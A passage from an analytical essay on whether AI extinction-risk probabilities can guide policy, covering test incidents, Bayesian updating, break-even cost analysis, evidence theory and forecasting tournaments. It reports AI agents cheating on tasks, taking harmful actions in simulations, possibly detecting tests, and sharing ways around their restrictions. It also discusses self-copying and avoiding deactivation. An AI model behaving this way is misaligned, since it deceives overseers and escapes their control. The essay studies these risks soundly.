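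The 21% is also a better guide to the model's behaviour than six in 141,006, because Anthropic's scans covered many models and many kinds of test, and most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A model that has no opportunity to attack a real system will not attack one, whatever its dispositions. But 43 runs of one unusual exercise, with safeguards off, cannot establish how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

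Newer models have behaved better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This suggests developers can reduce the problem. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. If they are detecting the tests, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

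### How often models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan made a wider comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

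These results support the second premise in one respect: no developer wants its product to cheat, yet all of these models sometimes did. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar runs. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so cheating seems to depend heavily on how a company trains its models. The three models that cheated least are also among the most capable public models, which counts against the idea that greater capability always brings worse behaviour. Cheating on an assignment is also very different from trying to seize power, although both could come from pursuing a goal without regard for the rules.

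### The argument from the empirical record

Some sceptics argue that the predicted dangers should have appeared by now. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design ever better machines. Sixty years later, El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. El Louadi added that people had devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that progress had followed smooth curves as companies spent more on computing power.

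El Louadi also argued that returns were diminishing. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. This part of the argument is weak because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks, however fast they are improving at other things.

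The absence of the predicted events is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely they would have been by 2025 if the danger were real. Take someone who starts with a 10% estimate, and assume for simplicity that a safe world would show no warning signs. If a dangerous world had a 90% chance of showing some by 2025, their absence lowers the estimate to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%.

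If a dangerous world had only a 20% chance of showing them so early, the estimate falls much less:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) = 8.2%.

The second case is closer to what most concerned writers believed, because they expected the worst dangers from systems far more capable than those of 2025. Most of the sixty years are very weak evidence that the risk is low, since no computer in 1975 or 1995 could have done AI research. The absence of extinction is even weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

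The evidence on self-improvement partly changed in 2026. In October, METR assessed Anthropic and found that its AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding and adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up that month. AI now probably accelerates AI research in at least one company, but no one has shown that the process can run without people.

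Misaligned behaviour has also harmed real organisations, though El Louadi could not have reported this in 2025. The incidents were not lethal and did not demonstrate autonomous strategic awareness. Newer models misbehave in this way less often, which is some evidence that developers can correct the problem.

The record of incidents also depends on where people looked. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. Muncaster reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 messages on a little-known German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions, before independent researchers worked out what was happening. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. A clean record from before 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

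The same reasoning limits how far the incidents should raise anyone's estimate, because Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect accidents while AI is immature. If the events of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, an estimate of 10% would rise to about 14%, and an estimate of 1% to about 1.5%. Clear cases of a model hiding its actions from its developers or resisting shutdown in ordinary use should raise both estimates more, because they would be much less likely in a safe world.

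## Should policy rest on a probability at all?

Updating an estimate on new evidence assumes that someone already had a sensible estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that nobody has one for human extinction by AI. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, though they do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events and think the forecasts may be useful to academics and companies. They object because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that they could reasonably accept. Restricting freely downloadable AI models, for example, would burden particular people and companies because of a speculative danger. If the justification is a probability, somebody must be able to explain how it was reached.

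### Three ways to defend a forecast

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by subjective estimate.

*Induction* means estimating a probability by counting similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and the choice matters more when the event is unusual. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with past failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

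*Deduction* means calculating the risk from a reliable model. Asteroids are the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control that AI.

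That leaves *subjective estimates*, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Even so, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of the speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

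The essay is right that no reference class or theory yields a probability of extinction. It is less convincing when it treats all the remaining estimates as equally baseless. An argument with several premises can be partly deductive even if its inputs are judgements, and evidence can bear on one premise without determining the overall probability. The test escapes of 2026, for instance, are evidence about whether developers can make AI respect limits, though they can't establish whether the overall probability is 1% or 10%.

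### Why a good record does not help

If a forecaster cannot explain a figure, people sometimes trust it because she has been right before. Her record is less useful for very small risks, because scoring rules barely reflect errors in very small probabilities, a weakness that also limits LEAP's prizes. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first forecaster always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the Brier score, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better score. Under the *logarithmic score*, which penalises a forecaster more steeply the less likely she thought the actual outcome, the judge would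 still need about a hundred million.

Understating a small risk, by contrast, can badly hurt a forecaster's score. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who are unsure will therefore choose a figure near the top of the range they find plausible. They add that scoring rules favour the average of that range, although the median may be closer to what someone believes.

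The difference described in their last point is real, but it isn't a bias. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the true risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her median estimate is 0.01%, but her average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. An insurer covering many unrelated risks like this would have to base its premiums on 1%, because it would have to pay out on about 1% of them. Policymakers deciding how much to spend on protection should also use the average.

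The essay gives several other reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Some forecasters are also effective altruists. Once a tournament publishes its medians, later participants may start from those figures and adjust them only slightly.

### What a forecast is for

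In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) asks what people want forecasts to achieve. Harford observes that people often make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more serious by requiring a measurable outcome and a deadline, so that anyone could check the answer afterwards. Harford notes that waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory way to check a forecast that all humans will die.

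Some forecasts help people make decisions, but even an accurate one can omit what the decision depends on. Harford recalls a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have stopped the company from making the wrong product. Similarly, a minister who knew that the risk of extinction was exactly 1% still would not know whether to worry more about terrorists, laboratory accidents or a gradual handover of power to machines.

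Harford sees more use in forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can observe and learn from. AIRO, a new project involving Tetlock, has AI systems forecast a range of harms caused by AI, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. The systems put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of observable milestones, but warn that a precise question may be too narrow to matter. For example, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by graduate exams in three subjects.

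Other critics would stop assigning probabilities to extinction altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches only produces another. Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning people but stop attaching percentages. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, sees the damage from such numbers as political, and borrows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's phrase "technologies of hubris" for calculations that turn a public choice into a technical matter on which only certified experts may speak.

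Recht's concern is a good reason to publish the assumptions behind a number, but a weaker reason to replace the number with words. Words such as "remote" and "negligible" are forecasts too, and they are harder to challenge. When the economist Tyler Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, asked whether this meant 33%, 5% or 1%. Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

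### An unknown risk is not a small one

Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology and that society should therefore go ahead with it. Alexander calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, they would have no reference class and no theory of alien behaviour, but few people would conclude that the ship was harmless.

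Base rates do not support the conclusion on their own, because each side can choose a different one. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But by Alexander's count, about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and the successor replaced its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Anyone who prefers the first comparison needs an argument about AI itself to show why it is more like an invention than a successor species.

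Alexander goes too far when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. If the possibilities are that AI exterminates humanity or doesn't, this rule gives extinction a probability of one in two. Treating three possibilities equally, that AI exterminates humanity, harms it or leaves it unharmed, gives one in three. Ignorance alone doesn't justify either figure, or one as low as one in a million.

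Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy outright, since they say that governments should act. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One reader of the essay asked why the policies need not also be helpful if the risk is *high*. The omission matters because a policy that helps even when the risk is negligible is worth having for its other benefits alone, so it is selected without considering the possibility of catastrophe. Fire insurance would fail this test because it wastes money if the risk of fire is negligible. People buy it because they do not know that the risk is negligible.

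The essay is also one-sided about bias. It mentions in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but sets the reasons aside because those who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. Those reasons still matter for estimating the risk, whoever bears that burden. People who expected AI to kill everyone may have refused to work on it, leaving less worried people to answer the surveys. Staff at AI companies often own shares whose value depends on continued development.

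Failed warnings are also embarrassing, which may deter people from making them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller (not Milton Mueller, who wrote about loopholes) lists several, including the scholar Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. The list is a good reason to distrust confident prophecies of disaster, although if a prophecy of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

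Another of the essay's readers raised a difficulty that affects high and low estimates alike. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then estimate how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, since it exists only because people develop it, and companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary business. Any estimate of the risk from AI therefore includes a guess about how much people will do to reduce it. If a minister hears that the risk is low and cancels the safety programmes that the forecaster was counting on, the forecast no longer applies.

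### When a small probability is enough

A government can sometimes decide without knowing the probability, by asking how high it would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. A protective measure pays for itself if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, r is the fraction of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and C is the cost. Dividing C by r × L gives the *break-even probability*.

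Take a catastrophe that kills 820 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and value each life at $1 million. The loss is $820 trillion. A measure that removes 10% of the risk and costs $100 billion breaks even at

$100 billion / (0.1 × $820 trillion) = 0.12%.

An adviser who puts the risk at 0.5% should therefore support the measure, even though 0.5% sounds low. LEAP's median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If the measure applied only until 2030, its expected benefit would be slightly below its cost if progress is slow and well above it if progress is rapid.

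The calculation can also show that a risk is too small to justify a measure. If the risk were one in a million, the same measure would be worth at most $82 million, less than a thousandth of its cost. This partly answers the worry about Pascal's wager, which Narayanan and Kapoor share, because when the possible loss is large but finite, a low enough probability can still justify rejecting a measure.

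Changing the inputs changes the break-even probability enormously:

| Cost and value of a life | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, $10 million | 0.012% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| $100 billion, $1 million | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |
| $10 trillion, $1 million | 12% | never | never |

The value of a life accounts for only part of this. US agencies use about $10 million, which would be high for a worldwide average. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, reports that the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 from what society spends on asteroid protection. With that figure, the first example breaks even at 0.16% instead of 0.12%. The cost and effectiveness of the measure matter more. A safety research programme might belong in the second row and a long halt to AI development in the third, so a person who puts the risk at 1% could support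 the research and oppose the halt without contradiction.

The method comes from John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, who are not known as alarmists and used it to criticise American security spending. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they assumed that the $75 billion rise in annual spending on domestic counterterrorism after 2001 had halved the risk of attacks. The increase would then break even only if there would otherwise have been about 300 attacks a year as costly as the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. They considered that wildly implausible and concluded that the increase was probably too large.

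In Mueller and Stewart's own table, very large losses can justify spending even when attacks are rare. For a nuclear explosion in central New York that causes $5 trillion in damage, one attempt every 33 years would be enough, though they think terrorists are very unlikely to manage this. Similarly, Mueller's ridicule of the 10% figure for AI doesn't settle whether spending to reduce the risk is justified, because the probability needed under his own method may be only a small fraction of that figure.

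In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the $85,000 that the economy produces per person in a year. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, ignores future generations, and asks what share of national income should be spent on reducing the danger. Across 10 million simulations, with the risk varying between 0% and 2%, the best share averaged 8.1%.

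In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was nothing. In Jones's model, the first dollar is worth spending only if the effectiveness of the spending, multiplied by the value of the lives it might save, exceeds 1. With his central assumptions the product is about 3, but it falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. A low estimate of either the risk or the effectiveness of spending can therefore justify spending nothing, and Jones had to assume both numbers.

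### Does the measure reduce the risk?

A sceptic can accept the formula and dispute r. Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the danger from a superintelligence is to slow AI down drastically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If so, r is zero for that measure. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that restricting development would probably *increase* existential risk, partly because of the worry about single points of failure that they raise in *AI as Normal Technology*.

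If they are right, r is negative, and no probability of catastrophe could justify the restriction. A higher probability would make it worse. Uncertainty about the sign also has a large effect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $100 billion measure removes 10% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 10%. The expected reduction is then

0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10% = 2%,

and the break-even probability rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected reduction is zero and the measure can never pay for itself by reducing the risk.

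The argument that restrictions might make extinction more likely is the best reply to anyone who thinks that enormous stakes make caution an easy choice, but it requires the sceptic to make a forecast too. If induction and theory cannot show how likely extinction is, they can hardly show that a licensing law would make it more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor offer qualitative reasons for their view, as their opponents do for theirs, and a government has to weigh both. The argument is also much weaker against measures with little potential to backfire, such as better outbreak surveillance or screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

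### Separating ignorance from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends still asking experts for a probability but adding two more questions. Lohn distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. For example, uncertainty about which side of an ordinary die will come up is aleatoric, while uncertainty about what someone has printed on the sides is epistemic. Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly epistemic, and that a single probability hides how much we don't know.

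His main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next roll shows one. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence that a star will come up has a strength of 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the chance could be as high as 4/6.

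In *evidence theory*, a branch of mathematics from the 1970s, the second answer is the *Belief* in a star and the third is its *Plausibility*. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Unlike a probability, a Belief of 80% that a claim is true does not imply a Belief of 20% that it is false. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, which is not evidence that he is innocent.

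Lohn proposes to record an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The star version of this triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals C, and Plausibility equals C + I. To convert a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves the ignorance out:

p = C / (C + N).

For the die this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3, as it should.

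Two triplets show what a single probability can conceal. Lohn cites a study in which sceptical forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned ones at 25% (the study's own summary gives 0.12% and 20%). The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The formula gives

0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.1% and 0.0005 / 0.002 = 25%.

Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, but would disagree about the strength of the evidence *against* it and about how much they do not know. The sceptics would give catastrophe a Plausibility of 50%, and the concerned group almost 100%. Lohn does not suggest that the groups actually held these views. He expects, from the reasons they gave, that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions that would show by how much.

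### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts' judgements. Suppose one expert's triplet is [0.15, 0.85, 0], meaning 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of no catastrophe, and another's is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their certainties gives an agreement of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's.

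*Dempster's rule* shares out the conflict in proportion to the agreement. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Lohn also works through two other readings of the same experts:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
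|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules can combine expert estimates of 15% and 20% into an answer of 4% because they treat the experts as independent sources. Each expert thinks catastrophe is unlikely, so the rules count their views as two separate pieces of evidence against it. That would be reasonable if the experts had examined different evidence, but people who debate AI risk have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, a form of averaging. It gives about 17% in this example, so an official who picked the wrong rule could report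 a risk four times too low.

### Testing the method

Lohn's formula for probability fails when an expert has modest evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. For the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], the formula gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0) = 1. Catastrophe comes out as certain, although the expert admits to knowing only a fifth of what matters. Any C above zero, even one in a million, gives the same result when N is zero. For total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

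A common alternative splits the ignorance, I, equally between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. This gives the problem case a more sensible probability of 60%. But with the triplets that Lohn assigned to the two groups, it also raises the sceptics' probability from 0.1% to 25% and the concerned group's from 25% to 50%.

His broader point still holds, because the two groups could share one Belief under the new formula, where [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] gives 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] gives 25%. But the sceptics now have to claim almost complete knowledge. If ignorance is split equally, a probability of 0.1% allows at most 0.2% ignorance. Someone who gives a very low probability and admits to knowing little must therefore believe that ignorance should count mostly in favour of safety, perhaps because new technologies have never wiped out humanity. That belief may be reasonable, but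 it comes from a choice of reference class, not from the mathematics.

Lohn also acknowledges that different rules for combining evidence give different answers, that none suits every case, and that some results are paradoxical. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule yields certainty that the patient has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

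Like probabilities, Belief and Plausibility are guesses about something that may be unknowable, and Lohn advises policymakers to be just as sceptical of them. They might be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He recommends them chiefly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk, and accepts that probability may be the best tool for some problems.

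Policymakers can ask Lohn's two extra questions without doing any of this arithmetic. How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? An adviser who puts the risk at 0.5% would have to answer the second question with more than doubts about the evidence for catastrophe. An adviser who says that nobody knows would be conceding that the evidence against catastrophe is weak, which makes the Plausibility of catastrophe high. Lohn expects that such answers could produce alarmingly large numbers and lead governments to act more aggressively.

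## Why does the disagreement survive long discussion?

When two advisers disagree because they have seen different evidence, discussion should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice with people who disagree about AI risk, first over four months and then over eight weeks. The participants' estimates barely converged either time.

### The 2022 tournament

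The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and then in mixed teams, with an incentive to share persuasive arguments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

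The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other possible causes of extinction, but the groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups often agreed about AI's near future, and researchers have since checked those short-run forecasts against events.

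Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute responded with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work out together what divides them and what would settle the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 on this one question. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) later presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

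Eleven of the participants were *sceptics*, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven, the *concerned* group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

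Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which machines permanently controlled billions of people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility that people would survive an AI takeover, which is not a much more optimistic view.

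The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, with five raising their estimates and four lowering them. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to recent AI progress, which included the newly released GPT-4.

One sceptic, who first put the risk at one in 100 million, noticed an inconsistency: the sceptic saw about a 50% chance of changing the estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards, but a consistent forecaster's estimate should already equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. For example, if an estimate has a 50% chance of rising tenfold and a 50% chance of staying the same, that average is 5.5 times the present figure. The sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, the second time with "very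 little in the way of logic".

### Did they misunderstand each other?

The first hypothesis was that people disagree because they have not properly engaged with the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

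At the end, each side named the best arguments for both positions, and its account of the other side's case mostly matched what that side had written. Compared with the short readings in Field's experiment, this is a much stronger test of whether low estimates come from not knowing the arguments. For these sceptics, at least, not knowing the arguments is a poor explanation of their low estimates.

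When the sceptics described the concerned group's position, they left out the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, which was on the concerned group's own list. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed this out.

### How to score a crux

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Researchers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate should be if the event did *not* happen, since the two estimates, weighted by how likely the person thought each outcome was, must average to the person's present estimate.

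Take an invented example:

| | Sceptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| Chance of the crux event | 10% | 60% | |
| Risk estimate if it happens | 0.8% | 28% | 27.2 points |
| Risk estimate if it does not | 0.02% | 8% | about 8 points |

The event would be highly informative to both people. The sceptic's estimate would rise eightfold, but the concerned forecaster's would rise by more percentage points, so the two estimates would end up further apart.

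Rosenberg and colleagues use two scores to describe this. *Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. *Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people, and is negative if it should increase it. To calculate the second score, one has to know how likely the event is, which the two people also disagree about. The researchers take the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds are 1/9 and 3/2, so the mean is √(1/9 × 3/2) = 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 29%. The expected gap is then

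0.29 × 27.2 + 0.71 × 8 = 13.6 points.

This is well below 19.9, so the question is a good crux even though one of its two answers would widen the gap.

Whether the gap widens also depends on the scale. The concerned forecaster's estimate is now 200 times the sceptic's. If the event happens it will be 35 times as high, and if not, 400 times. The study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on the grounds that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It asks how much each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For two estimates p and q, the total works out as

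(p − q) × log₁₀ [odds(p) / odds(q)],

where odds(p) means p / (1 − p). In the example, disagreement is 0.48 now, 0.46 if the event happens and 0.21 if it does not. So an event that widens the gap in points slightly narrows it by the study's own measure.

### What would bring the groups closer by 2030?

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude from evaluations by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The report gives two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, as examples. Blake, a sceptic, put the overall risk at 0.2% and would raise that to 0.22% after such a finding and lower it to 0.196% without one. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and would raise it to 30.5% with the finding and lower it to 19.4% without it.

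Their gap of 22.7 points would therefore grow to about 30 if METR reported these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it did not. Both thought the finding unlikely, so the expected gap is about a point smaller than the present one, a reduction of 5.35% on the study's scale. Most of that reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried after several uneventful years, rather than Blake becoming more worried.

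The table gives each group's median answers for selected cruxes. The last column shows the median expected change in disagreement across all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance, and risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance, and risk if it happens | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25%, 25% | 1%, 1% | narrows 5.35% |
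| A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20%, 25% | 5%, 0.2% | narrows 2.8% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, 40% | 2%, 0.2% | narrows 2.1% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15%, 32% | 2%, 0.3% | narrows 1.4% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | widens 1.6% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65%, 20% | 15%, 0.1% | widens 7.1% |
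| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 6% | 3%, 0.1% | widens 10.3% |

The groups expected different things by 2030. For example, the concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment, while the sceptics gave 10%. But these differences explain little of the gap, because participants still disagreed about the risk when they supposed that the same event had happened. Even if METR made its finding, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. However, the study asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change their estimates much more.

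The question about mathematics covered the Collatz conjecture and the Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems that were unsolved in 2023. The sceptics thought such a breakthrough was twice as likely as the concerned group did, but neither side expected it to change their estimate of the risk much. The 2026 test escapes matter more because they bear on the METR question. Agents obtained resources and internet access, but the METR question also requires that they copy themselves and avoid deactivation.

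Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would reconsider if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. The concerned group would reconsider if alignment researchers became less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. Still, these answers mean that an announcement by one side's experts is unlikely to persuade the other side.

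Participants disagreed even about whether some evidence should make them more or less worried about AI. Ten said a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said neither. Some reasoned that machines productive enough to cause such growth would be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control them.

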